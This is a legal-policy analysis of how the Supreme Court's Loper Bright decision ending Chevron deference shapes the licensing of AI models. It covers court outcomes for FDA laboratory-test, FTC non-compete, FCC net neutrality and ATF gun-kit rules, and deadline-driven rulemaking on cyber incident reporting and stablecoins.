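### Kagan's case for expertise

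Kagan argued that many ambiguities in regulatory statutes are not really legal puzzles. One of her examples is whether a certain polymer counts as a protein under a law the Food and Drug Administration uses to regulate proteins. Another is whether western gray squirrels in Washington State are distinct from those elsewhere, because the Endangered Species Act protects "distinct" populations. A dictionary is little help with either question, but the agencies employ scientists who study such things.

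Kagan thought Congress would normally want the agency to fill a gap in a statute, and expertise was only one reason. Agencies also know how the pieces of a regulatory program fit together, and they answer to an elected President when a choice involves competing values. Congress had known about Chevron for decades, almost never wrote a different rule into a statute, and declined to pass bills that would have abolished it.

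Kagan mentions AI only briefly in her dissent, in a list of matters on which she expected judges to play "a commanding role." She had said more at the hearing in January 2024, when she asked the fishermen's lawyer to imagine that Congress had passed an AI law. She suggested that Congress would know the law had gaps, because it could barely see a week ahead on the subject, and that it would not want courts to fill them.

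Roberts answered that courts interpreted technical statutes long before Chevron, with help from the parties and the agency itself. He argued that ambiguity often results from oversight or the limits of language, so it is poor evidence that Congress meant to leave a decision to the agency. He also objected that Chevron applied even to questions unrelated to an agency's expertise and let agencies reverse their positions whenever the administration changed.

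Stability would be valuable to AI developers, who commit billions of dollars to projects that outlast a presidential term. But it is a drawback in a field that changes this fast. Under Chevron, an agency could change its interpretation of an ambiguous term, even after a court had adopted a different one. Now a court's reading generally lasts until Congress amends the law or a higher court disagrees. If a judge decided in 2028 that "training" a model excludes later fine-tuning, the agency would be bound by that definition even if fine-tuning became the main source of dangerous capabilities.

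Kagan also cited research finding that judges agreed more often, and divided less along partisan lines, when they applied Chevron. If so, the outcome of a challenge to an AI rule may now depend more on which judges hear it.

### A compute threshold under three legal regimes

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to release an AI model "posing catastrophic risk" without a license from the Commerce Department. Commerce issues a rule that every model trained with more than 10^26 operations poses such a risk. A developer that has trained a model with twice that many operations sues. It presents test results that show no dangerous capabilities, and argues that its model poses no catastrophic risk and so needs no license.

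**Under Chevron**, Commerce would probably win. Congress did not say how to identify a catastrophic risk, so the court would move to step two. Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger, but it is related to capability and a company can calculate it before training begins. That makes the rule a reasonable reading of the statute, even if the judge thinks testing each model would fit the statute's words better. Commerce could later lower the threshold or switch to capability tests and receive deference again.

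**Under Loper Bright with a silent statute**, the developer has a better chance. The judge would ask what "posing catastrophic risk" most naturally means. The phrase seems to describe the particular model, and the developer has evidence that its model is safe. The developer's case is stronger if another section of the law uses a compute threshold, perhaps for reporting, because that would suggest Congress knew how to write one. The herring fishermen make the same kind of argument about the three groups that must pay.

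Commerce could argue that "risk" includes uncertainty, and that nobody can rule out dangerous capabilities in a model this large. Under Skidmore, the court would give some weight to a careful technical explanation. It would also defer to the agency's finding that compute predicts capability, if the evidence supported it. But it would still have to decide whether the law lets Commerce use compute instead of judging each model. The result is hard to predict, though a fixed threshold with no exceptions would probably lose. Commerce could improve its odds by presuming that models above 10^26 operations are risky and letting developers prove otherwise.

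A licensing statute could also omit any mention of compute but include a general power to issue rules "necessary and appropriate" to carry out the program. A court relied partly on that phrase when it upheld the herring rule in 2025. Commerce would cite the phrase, but another court could read it more narrowly, and the First Circuit may soon do so.

**Under Loper Bright with an express delegation**, Commerce would very likely win. If the law required a license for models posing "catastrophic risk, as defined by the Secretary by regulation," the best reading would be that Congress wanted the Secretary to choose the definition. The developer could still argue that Commerce ignored evidence, failed to explain why it chose 10^26 operations, or defined the term too broadly. A threshold of 10^20, for example, would be hard to defend as a definition of catastrophic risk because it would cover models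 that small companies and students train. Within those limits, Commerce could change its threshold as the technology changed, provided it gave good reasons.

None of these outcomes depends on the major questions doctrine, because Congress created the license itself. Loper Bright applies to every dispute over what a statute means, including minor ones like whether a company that modifies someone else's model is a "developer." The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress only when an agency claims an extraordinary power. An agency that tried to create the license under an old product-safety law would therefore face both tests.

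### How agencies have fared since 2024

The most detailed count so far is in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), which examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57%. The paper counts a win whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if it rejected the rule for another reason. Goodwin and Holm work at the Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation.

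| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier Chevron holding controlled | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court found the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

The usual benchmark, *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), covers 1,558 agency interpretations that appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them. They upheld about 77% when they applied Chevron, but the 71% is a fairer comparison with the 57% because it also includes cases in which judges cited Chevron without applying it. The drop is about 14 percentage points. The 57% is based on only 91 cases, so chance alone could move it by about ten points in either direction, and the two studies cover different mixes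 of courts and disputes. Agencies probably win less often than before, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The 89% win rate for delegated discretion is encouraging for an AI law with an express delegation, but it rests on 18 cases. It also partly reflects how judges write opinions. Judges may be more willing to see a delegation in the text when they find the agency's reading sensible, and more likely to call the statute unambiguous when they reject that reading. Some of the terms at issue, such as "crime of child abuse," come from immigration law and have little in common with a technical standard. An explicit "as defined by the Secretary" makes it much harder for a judge to deny that Congress delegated anything.

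Skidmore seems to have made little difference. In the 49 cases where courts found the best reading themselves, judges considered at least one Skidmore factor in 15. Agencies won eight of those 15 (53%) and 19 of the other 34 (56%). Appeals courts also disagree about how to use Skidmore. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron’s End* reports that the Ninth Circuit applied it so generously that some observers saw a revival of Chevron, while the Fifth Circuit questioned whether it has any value now.

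Ryan Mulvey, who worked on the fishermen's Supreme Court case, replied to Goodwin and Holm for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. He accepts agencies' lower win rate but considers it a good result, because Chevron had encouraged them to exceed their authority. He also argues that Loper Bright does not require courts to decide whether a statute is ambiguous before they look for its best reading. He is right about the opinion, though some judges evidently still reason that way. He concedes that a determined judge could use delegations to bring back something like Chevron.

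*Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026), which covers a much longer period, casts doubt on whether deference rules change outcomes at all. It used language models to analyze about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875. Agencies did not consistently win more often after courts became more deferential, either in the late 1930s or after Chevron in 1984. Stiglitz suggests that judges lack the time to examine most agency decisions from scratch, so they tend to defer whatever the formal rule, but that they can usually reach the result they want in the few cases they care about strongly.

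This seems to conflict with Barnett and Walker, who found that agencies won almost 25 percentage points more often when courts applied Chevron than when they did not. But judges had some choice over whether to apply Chevron, and may have applied it mainly when they already found the agency's reading acceptable. Stiglitz also acknowledges that win rates can hide a real effect. If agencies expect more deference, they may take bolder positions and lose about as often as before. After Loper Bright, agencies may avoid proposing legally risky rules, which would then never appear in counts of court cases. Stiglitz did not measure the period since 2024.

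### The predictions about AI

Kagan predicted "a massive shock to the legal system." Courts cited the decision more than 400 times in its first six months, according to *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025), but the effect on results has been smaller. In January 2026, a Justice Department lawyer said that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, 2026). The department has an interest in saying so because it defends agencies in court, but a report on a panel of tax and administrative lawyers that month had a similar headline, *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* (Shaw, 2026).

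Many writers on AI policy in 2024 expected agencies to find it harder to apply old statutes to AI. They also worried that judges without technical training would decide technical questions, and that Congress would have to write far more detailed laws than it could realistically keep up to date. Opponents of regulation often predicted the same effects and welcomed them.

The prediction about old statutes looks broadly right, but Loper Bright is only part of the reason. The major questions doctrine already threatened any attempt to base an AI licensing system on a general law, and Chevron deference would not have protected such a system. The loss of deference matters more for modest rules under existing statutes, such as a reporting requirement or a new definition, which an agency could once have based on an ambiguous phrase.

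The Skidmore figures give some support to the worry about technical questions, since agencies did no better when courts considered the Skidmore factors. But judges still defer to agencies on the underlying facts, and many of the hardest questions in AI cases will be factual, such as whether a test reliably detects a dangerous capability.

The end of Chevron deference requires less extra detail in statutes than has been claimed. A statute can name the risk, require a license and, with a few extra words, let the Secretary define the key terms by regulation. It doesn't need to list every dangerous capability or predict the right compute threshold for 2030. Congress does have to agree on the words that delegate this authority. If legislators leave a dispute unresolved, a judge will now settle it, whereas they could once expect the agency to do so.

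## Four rules tested in court in 2024 and 2025

In about nine months after the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, courts ruled on four large rules that agencies had written while that doctrine was in force. Each agency relied on a statute that did not expressly cover what it wanted to regulate: medical tests that laboratories develop themselves, non-compete clauses, broadband internet service and kits for building guns at home. Only the gun rule survived. These four hand-picked cases show how rules fail or survive, but Goodwin and Holm's 91 cases are a better guide to how often they do.

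### Laboratory tests

The FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests comes closest of the four to licensing a new technology under an old statute. A single laboratory designs, makes and runs each such test, for example to look for genetic signs of cancer. Under the rule, laboratories would have needed FDA authorization before offering many new tests, as companies that sell test kits already do.

The FDA relied on its power over medical devices, which Congress expanded in 1976. Manufacturers of riskier devices must get approval or clearance before selling them. The definition of a device covers instruments, machines, implants, reagents and any "similar or related article" intended for diagnosing or treating disease. Since 1992 the FDA had argued that this included laboratories' own tests, but it had generally chosen not to enforce the requirements. It changed course because laboratories had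 once used these tests mainly for local patients or rare conditions, but some now ran complex tests for patients across the country. The VALID Act, which would have given the FDA explicit authority over these tests, failed to pass in 2022.

The FDA published its proposal on October 3, 2023 and the final rule on May 6, 2024, only seven months later. The key amendment added ten words to an existing regulation, so that the regulation covered diagnostic products "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory." The FDA expected this to affect nearly 80,000 existing tests at almost 1,200 laboratories. It planned to phase in the requirements over four years, with premarket review last, and did not intend to enforce that review for most tests already in use.

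The American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group, sued in Texas that month, and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued in August. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas ruled for both groups on March 31, 2025 (*Final Judgment*, 2025), weeks before the first compliance deadline (Epstein Becker Green, *The LDT Final Rule Bites the Dust*).

Judge Sean Jordan held that a device is a physical object. Everything in the statutory list is tangible, whereas a laboratory test is a service that trained professionals perform using objects. The FDA may regulate the reagents and machines but not what the laboratory does with them. Jordan also pointed to a 1988 law under which a different agency certifies and inspects laboratories. Since Congress had created a separate system for laboratory work, it was unlikely to have put the same work under the device law. The Supreme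 Court had reasoned similarly about Congress's later tobacco laws.

The FDA reasonably replied that a laboratory that combines reagents, instruments and software into a test has made much the same thing as a company that sells a kit, and that a wrong result is just as dangerous to the patient. Under Chevron, that argument might have been enough to make the FDA's reading permissible. But Jordan had to find the best reading of the statute, and the FDA's long-standing claim of authority did not help much because the agency had rarely acted on it.

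The Department of Health and Human Services chose not to appeal, according to Levenson (2025), and the FDA restored the old wording that September. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, writes that the regulation of these tests has been one of the most contested issues in food and drug law for decades. A district judge settled the issue, at least for now, eleven months after the FDA published the rule.

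AI developers could make the same argument as the laboratories. Most customers never receive a copy of a frontier model, but send it questions over the internet and get answers back, which looks more like a service than a product. An agency that relied on an old law about "products" or "articles" would therefore have to argue that a hosted model counts as one. It would have some support, because the FDA already regulates certain medical software as a device, and a 2016 law that excludes some software from the definition of a device implies that other software falls within it. A new statute could avoid the dispute by covering both the training of a model and the sale of access to it.

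### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars workers from joining or starting a competing business after they leave a job. The FTC estimated that about 30 million Americans, or one worker in five, had signed one. Its rule would have banned nearly all new non-competes. It would also have made existing ones unenforceable, except those of senior executives, defined as people in policy-making positions who earned at least $151,164 a year.

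The FTC based its non-compete ban on two provisions of its 1914 statute. Section 5 empowers it to prevent "unfair methods of competition," which it normally does by bringing cases against individual companies. Section 6(g) lets it classify corporations and "make rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out" the law. The FTC reasoned that non-competes were an unfair method of competition and that section 6(g) allowed it to ban them all at once by rule.

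The FTC began studying the issue in 2018, proposed the rule on January 19, 2023 and published the final version on May 7, 2024. Ryan, a tax consulting firm, had already sued in Dallas on April 23, the day the agency adopted the rule. The US Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups joined the case. Judge Ada Brown blocked the rule for those five plaintiffs on July 3 and set it aside completely on August 20, 15 days before it was due to take effect.

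The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2024), held that section 6(g) covers only "housekeeping" rules about the agency's own procedures. The court noted that the section contains no penalty for breaking a rule, although Congress at the time usually included one when it gave agencies the power to make binding rules. The supposed power also appears in the second half of a clause about classifying corporations, seventh in a list of twelve mostly investigative powers. The FTC denied having such a power for its first 48 years, and it had not used section 6(g) to make a binding rule since 1978.

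The FTC's best answer was a 1973 decision, *National Petroleum Refiners v. FTC*, in which the D.C. Circuit had read the same words to allow binding rules. In 1975, Congress set out detailed procedures for FTC rules on "unfair or deceptive" practices, a separate category from competition, and added that this did not affect any authority the agency had to make rules about competition. The FTC saw that as confirmation of its power. Brown, who is not bound by the D.C. Circuit's decisions, read the 1975 clause as preserving whatever power existed without granting any. But in a separate case that July, a federal judge in Pennsylvania found that the FTC probably did have the authority.

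Brown also found the rule arbitrary. The FTC had relied on studies of how state policies affected workers and businesses, but no state had adopted a ban as broad as the FTC's. In her view, the agency had not explained why it needed to ban almost every non-compete instead of targeting the harmful ones, and it had dismissed alternatives too quickly.

An agency that licensed frontier models could have the same difficulty with evidence. Few governments, if any, have required a license to train a model, so the agency would have to rely on studies of weaker measures, such as reporting rules, or of other industries. Brown acknowledged that the Supreme Court does not require agencies to run their own studies, but she expected the evidence to match the breadth of the ban. Commerce would be safer if it explained in detail why mandatory testing or incident reports would not be enough, and why the license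 should cover every model above the threshold.

The FTC appealed in October 2024. In September 2025, under new leadership, it dropped the appeal, accepted the ruling and said it would pursue individual employers under section 5.

### How far one court's ruling reaches

Brown's July order protected the five plaintiffs but not the members of the business groups. Almost every other employer in the country still had to prepare for September 4, until the August order removed the rule for everyone.

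The FTC had asked Brown to limit the August order to the plaintiffs as well. She refused because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action and does not mention limiting that relief to particular parties. The Fifth Circuit, whose decisions she must follow, had recently held that such an order has "nationwide effect."

By then the Pennsylvania district judge had declined to block the rule, and a district judge in Florida had blocked it for a single company. If Brown's final order had covered only her five plaintiffs, the ban would have taken effect for most employers while the appeals continued. Because vacatur applies to everyone, an agency sued in several courts has to win every case to keep its rule in force.

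In Trump v. CASA, decided on June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court restricted a similar remedy. District judges had blocked the President's order limiting birthright citizenship, and their injunctions protected people nationwide, even those who had not sued. The Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. Their authority comes from a 1789 law that gave them the remedies English courts of equity traditionally offered, and those courts granted relief to the parties before them. A judge may still give a plaintiff complete relief, even if that also benefits others, and people in the same position can sue together as a class.

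An injunction forbids officials to enforce a policy, while vacatur cancels the rule itself. CASA was about a presidential order, and Justice Barrett's majority opinion left open in a footnote whether the Administrative Procedure Act authorizes vacatur. Brown's July order would have been acceptable under CASA because it protected only the plaintiffs. Her August order depends on whether the Act authorizes vacatur.

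The justices had already begun to disagree about whether courts can vacate a rule, which cancels it for everyone. In a 2023 immigration case, Justice Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Barrett, suggested that to "set aside" a rule might only mean to disregard it when deciding the case at hand. He doubted that Congress would have used two ordinary words to create a powerful new remedy in 1946. Justice Kavanaugh defended vacatur the following year in Corner Post, the truck stop's case about debit card fees. He wrote that lawyers in 1946 already used "set aside" to mean canceling a lower court's judgment, and that courts had been vacating rules for decades.

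Kavanaugh's strongest argument was that without vacatur, people whom a rule harms indirectly might have no useful remedy. The debit card rule applied to banks, not shops, so an order that stopped the government from enforcing it against Corner Post would not have helped the truck stop. An AI licensing rule might indirectly harm a hospital or software company that depends on a model whose developer cannot get a license.

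The developers would be less affected if the Court limited relief to the parties, because only a few companies train frontier models and each could afford its own lawsuit. But for a while, a developer that won in Texas could release a new model without a license while its competitors waited for theirs, giving them a strong reason to sue too. Congress could reduce this problem by sending all challenges to a single court of appeals, which would also stop challengers from trying several judges.

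### Net neutrality

Challenges to the Federal Communications Commission's 2024 net neutrality order ended up in a single court. The order barred broadband providers from blocking or slowing websites, or favoring sites that paid them. The agency claimed the power to treat providers as common carriers, a legal category that requires companies such as telephone companies to serve customers on fair and equal terms.

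Its authority to do so depended on two definitions that Congress wrote in 1996. A "telecommunications service" sends information of the user's choosing between points the user selects, "without change in the form or content." A company that provides one is a common carrier. An "information service" offers customers "a capability for" storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise using information by means of telecommunications, and its provider is not a common carrier. Everyone agreed that Netflix and Google provide information services, but they disputed which kind of service internet providers offer.

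For almost two decades the FCC classified internet access as an information service. It switched to calling it a telecommunications service in 2015 under President Obama, switched back in 2018 under President Trump, and switched again in 2024 under President Biden. The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 and 2018 orders because either reading was permissible under Chevron.

The FCC published its latest proposal on November 3, 2023 and the final order on May 22, 2024, six and a half months later. It moved quickly partly because it was largely restoring a policy it had adopted before. Industry groups sued in several appeals courts, and a judicial panel assigned all the cases to the Sixth Circuit. The court temporarily suspended the order on July 12, ten days before most of it was due to take effect, according to DWT's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025). It granted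 a longer stay on August 1, finding that net neutrality was probably a major question and that Congress had not clearly authorized the FCC to decide it.

On January 2, 2025, a different three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided the case without needing that doctrine. In *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the panel unanimously held that broadband is an information service. Judge Griffin focused on the word "capability." A provider only has to give customers the ability to store or process information, even if it does neither itself. A person who streams a film over broadband, for example, is retrieving information from Netflix's servers. The FCC's original position also counted against the agency, because the FCC had adopted it soon after the law passed.

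The FCC objected that, by this logic, a telephone company would also provide an information service, since callers get information from each other. Griffin answered that "information" in the statute means stored or recorded data, not the thoughts of the person on the other end of the line. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because callers can also reach voicemail and recorded menus. The court treated those as extras that do not change the nature of basic telephone service.

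In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court used Chevron to uphold an FCC decision that cable internet was an information service. Loper Bright preserved the results of such cases, so the broadband companies argued that *Brand X* had settled the matter. The Sixth Circuit ruled against the FCC but rejected this argument, holding that Loper Bright protects only the specific agency action the earlier court approved, in this case a 2002 order. An agency with an old Chevron victory would therefore have to defend its interpretation again, at least in the Sixth Circuit, if it put the same interpretation into a new rule.

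#### An express delegation that failed

The ruling's section on mobile broadband matters more for an AI statute because it concerns a term that Congress had given the FCC the power to define. Under a 1993 law, a mobile service is a common carrier if it connects with "the public switched network," which the FCC must define by regulation. In 2015 and again in 2024, the FCC defined that network to include internet addresses as well as telephone numbers. It argued that Congress had delegated the definition so that the agency could keep up with technology.

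The Sixth Circuit rejected the FCC's new definition of "the public switched network." It found that the phrase meant the telephone network in 1993, and that the word "the" referred to one particular network. The court said the FCC could fill in details but could not change the phrase's original meaning. It also noted that in 2012 Congress had mentioned "the public Internet" and "the public switched network" as separate things. The D.C. Circuit had accepted the FCC's definition in 2016, under Chevron.

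An express delegation is still the best protection an agency can have, but how much it protects depends on which term Congress lets the agency define. "Frontier model" has no long-settled legal meaning, so a secretary with power to define it would have a lot of discretion. "Training" is riskier because engineers already use the word for the process that sets a model's weights. If developers later found a way to add dangerous capabilities without changing the weights, a court might hold that the secretary could not define that as training. Congress could prevent this by giving the secretary power to cover "training or any other process that substantially increases a model's capabilities."

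Advocacy groups that had defended the order decided in August 2025 not to take the case to the Supreme Court, and the FCC's new leadership opposed net neutrality. The defeat therefore ended the federal rules, but Cambridge's *Loper Bright Delivers Another Death Blow to Net Neutrality* points out that broadband companies are still subject to state laws, such as the one California passed in 2018.

### Gun kits

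Since 1968, the Gun Control Act has required companies that make or sell firearms to get a federal license, check buyers' backgrounds, keep sales records and mark each gun with a serial number. In recent years, companies began selling kits that people can assemble into guns at home. Some sellers maintained that none of these requirements applied because a kit was not a firearm. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of the resulting untraceable "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

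The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) responded with a rule that applied the Act to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun, and to partly finished frames and receivers, the parts that hold a gun's firing mechanism. ATF relied on its power to make rules "necessary to carry out" the Act and on the Act's definition of a firearm. That definition covers any weapon, "including a starter gun," that fires a projectile with an explosive, is designed to do so or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers "the frame or receiver of any such weapon."

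ATF proposed the rule on May 21, 2021 and published the final version 11 months later, on April 26, 2022. Gun makers and hobbyists sued in Texas that August. Judge Reed O'Connor blocked the rule for one company in September and vacated it for everyone on June 30, 2023. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 that August to keep the rule in force during the appeals, and the Fifth Circuit then ruled against most of the provisions the plaintiffs had challenged. In February 2024 the government asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, and it won 7–2 on March 26, 2025.

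#### Existing words, new product

In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court treats the case as one of ordinary statutory interpretation. Its example is a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which contained every part needed for a semiautomatic pistol. A person who had never seen such a kit before assembled it in 21 minutes with common tools.

Gorsuch first asked whether the kit was a "weapon." He reasoned that people often use the name of a man-made object for an unfinished version if its purpose is obvious. A friend might call an unassembled IKEA purchase a table, for example, and a rifle is still a weapon when its owner has taken it apart for cleaning. The statute supports this reading because Congress listed starter guns as weapons, even though they fire blanks until someone modifies them. Someone with no special knowledge can convert a starter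 gun in less than an hour, so a kit that takes 21 minutes must also count as "readily" convertible.

The rule on frames was harder to defend, because the clause about frames and receivers does not mention conversion. The plaintiffs and Justice Thomas, who dissented, argued that Congress had left it out on purpose. Gorsuch replied that "frame," like "table," can describe something nearly finished, and that another section of the Act uses the word for unfinished items. ATF had also treated some unfinished frames as firearms for decades. The plaintiffs said they accepted that earlier practice, and Gorsuch thought this concession nearly decided the issue.

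The plaintiffs' best argument about kits was that Congress knew how to regulate parts when it wanted to. The Act's definitions of silencers and destructive devices both mention a "combination of parts," but the clause about weapons does not. Gorsuch accepted that the clause is therefore narrower than those definitions, but not that it excludes every kit, however complete.

#### An attack on the whole rule

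The plaintiffs argued that the Act covered no kits or unfinished frames at all, rather than only that it did not cover their own products. They also accepted that they had to show the rule was inconsistent with the statute on its face, so a single clear example of a covered product was enough to defeat them. The Court did not decide how incomplete a kit must be before it stops being a weapon. A commentary from the Independent Institute, which disagrees with the ruling, stresses that the justices gave no opinion on whether ATF may apply the rule to particular items. The case went back to the Fifth Circuit, and sellers of less complete kits can still argue that theirs fall outside the Act.

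This part of the decision may not help other agencies as much as it helped ATF. The dissenters questioned whether the plaintiffs should have had to meet such a demanding test, and the majority did not decide which test was proper because neither side had argued about it. The laboratories, employers and broadband companies also challenged entire rules, and they won because the judges found that the agencies lacked the power they claimed in every case the rules covered. For example, the judges found that no laboratory test was a device and that the FTC had no power to issue any competition rule of this kind.

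Of the three rules that failed, the laboratory test rule is most like ATF's. In both cases, Congress had long ago required government permission for a category of products, and the agency argued that something new belonged in that category. But the gun law gave ATF's argument stronger support, because it expressly covered things that needed more work before they could fire, and Congress had not set up a separate system for kits as it had for laboratories. ATF had also acted on its reading of the law for decades, while the FDA had mostly only asserted its own.

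But the comparison is limited because the FDA never appealed its loss in Texas, so nobody knows whether higher courts would have agreed with Judge Jordan. ATF also lost in a Texas district court, and then in the Fifth Circuit. Its rule survived because the government appealed to the Supreme Court.

VanDerStok could help an agency that already licenses a type of product and wants to cover versions that use AI. It would be much less useful for licensing frontier models generally, because the agency would need an existing license requirement whose words naturally describe them. If Congress passed such a requirement, a developer would probably do better to argue that its own model fell outside the definition than to challenge the whole rule.

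### Timing and the change of administration

The three rules that failed all appeared in the Federal Register between May 6 and May 22, 2024. The timing was probably deliberate, because agencies were trying to finish early enough to keep the next Congress from using the Congressional Review Act against their rules. They succeeded, but the administration that took over after the election did not appeal the laboratory ruling, dropped the non-compete appeal and did not want to revive net neutrality. In each case, the first court decision on whether the rule was lawful was effectively final.

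The gun rule was two years older. Biden's lawyers had argued the case in the Supreme Court by October 2024, so only the decision was left when Trump took office. A licensing rule with doubtful legal authority would need a similar head start. If an agency publishes the rule in the last year of a presidency, it may lose its first case, and the next administration may not want to appeal.

In the table, the first decisive ruling is the first one on whether the rule was lawful, not on whether to suspend it while the case was pending.

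| Rule | Source of authority | Proposal to final rule | Final rule to first court ruling | Final rule to first decisive ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | medical device law, 1976 | 7 months | 11 months | 11 months | vacated; no appeal |
| Non-compete ban | general competition law, 1914 | 15½ months | 2 months | 3½ months | set aside before it took effect; appeal dropped |
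| Net neutrality | communications laws, 1934 to 1996 | 6½ months | 2 months | 7 months | stayed, then set aside |
| Gun kits | gun licensing law, 1968 | 11 months | 4 months | 14 months | vacated in 2023; upheld by the Supreme Court 35 months after publication |

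## Cyber incident reports and stablecoins: rulemaking under a statutory deadline

In two recent laws, Congress gave regulators clear authority and a deadline, but regulators missed both deadlines. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires many organizations to report serious cyberattacks to the government, and the rule implementing it is more than a year late. The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires a license to issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually a dollar. The first of the main stablecoin rules was three months late.

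A late rule also has different consequences under the two laws. Nobody has to report a cyberattack under the 2022 law until the final rule takes effect, but the ban on unlicensed stablecoins begins on January 18, 2027, even if some of the rules are unfinished.

### The cyber reporting rule

President Biden signed the cyber law on March 15, 2022. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, 24 months to propose a rule and another 18 months to finalize it. CISA published the proposal on April 4, 2024, about three weeks late. The final rule was therefore due in early October 2025.

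Congress required organizations to report an attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, but left the two most important definitions to CISA. A "covered entity" is an organization in a critical infrastructure sector that meets a definition CISA sets in the final rule, and a "covered cyber incident" must also meet a definition set in that rule. This kind of express delegation protects an agency after Loper Bright. It also meant that CISA had to decide who would have to report, which was the hardest political question.

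The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, food, health care and commercial buildings. CISA thought most American organizations belonged to at least one, with exceptions such as law firms and advertising agencies. It proposed to cover every organization in these sectors that was too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that met special criteria, such as hospitals with at least 100 beds. It estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, with the government bearing a little under half.

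Critics objected that an organization's size is a poor measure of its importance, since a large hotel or food company may run nothing that the country depends on. CISA replied that larger organizations have more resources for reporting, and that a broad sample of attacks helps it spot campaigns early. Size is also easy to check. A training-compute threshold for frontier models would be easy to check too, but compute is likewise a poor measure of a model's importance.

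Critics also objected to CISA's proposed definition of a "substantial" incident. Three of its four tests required real harm, such as a serious loss of data or a halt in operations. The fourth covered any unauthorized access through a cloud provider or another supplier, and critics complained that it set no minimum level of damage. A minor breach at a contractor could have triggered a report from each of its large customers.

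Many companies already report attacks to other regulators. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* explains that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The 2022 law lets a company file once only if another agency collects substantially similar information and has signed an agreement with CISA. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many commenters wanted CISA to narrow the rule, make it less burdensome and fit it more closely to other agencies' existing requirements. Some lawmakers who had worked on the law also thought CISA had gone further than Congress intended.

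CISA moved its target to May 2026 and held public meetings to hear more about the rule's scope. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security disrupted that schedule, and by July the target was September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA had also lost roughly a third of its workforce in 2025 and was still rebuilding while it finished the rule (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

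The final rule reached the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino. In September, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). This suggests that the White House wants the rule but cares at least as much about limiting overlap as about speed.

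If the review takes the full 90 days and publication takes the usual two or three weeks, the rule will appear in mid-January 2027. With the 60-day wait for major rules, it would take effect in mid-March, five years after Biden signed the law. The rule could also give companies longer to comply.

### The stablecoin rules

The GENIUS Act (U.S. Congress, *119th Congress Public Law 27*) creates a licensing system in the sense used here, because it prohibits issuing a payment stablecoin in the United States without a regulator's approval. Anyone who knowingly takes part in a violation faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to five years in prison.

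Several regulators share responsibility for stablecoin issuers. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) explains that a bank or credit union applies to its usual federal regulator to issue stablecoins through a subsidiary. Other companies apply to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury Department that supervises national banks. A nonbank issuer with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins outstanding can choose state supervision instead if the state's rules are "substantially similar" to the federal ones.

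President Trump signed the Act on July 18, 2025. Section 13 gave each of these regulators a year to issue rules through "appropriate notice and comment rulemaking" (Counsel Stack, *12 U.S.C. § 5913*). That requirement made it hard to save time by issuing an interim final rule.

The deadline seems to have sped up the proposals. In *Five Rulemakings in Ten Weeks* (2026), the law firm Cahill counted five in about ten weeks in the spring of 2026 and attributed the pace to the statute. But no regulator had finished its main rules when the deadline arrived, according to The Block's *US regulators miss GENIUS Act's one-year deadline for final stablecoin rules* (2026). The credit union regulator had closed comments on its second package only the day before. A joint proposal on checking customers' identities was open for comment until August 21.

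| Regulator | Main subject | Main proposals | Final by July 18, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC | national banks' subsidiaries and nonbank issuers | March 2026 | no; final rule on October 21 |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | subsidiaries of the banks it supervises | spring 2026 | no |
| National Credit Union Administration | credit unions' subsidiaries | February and May 2026 | no |
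| Treasury | standards for state regimes; money laundering and sanctions | spring 2026 | no |
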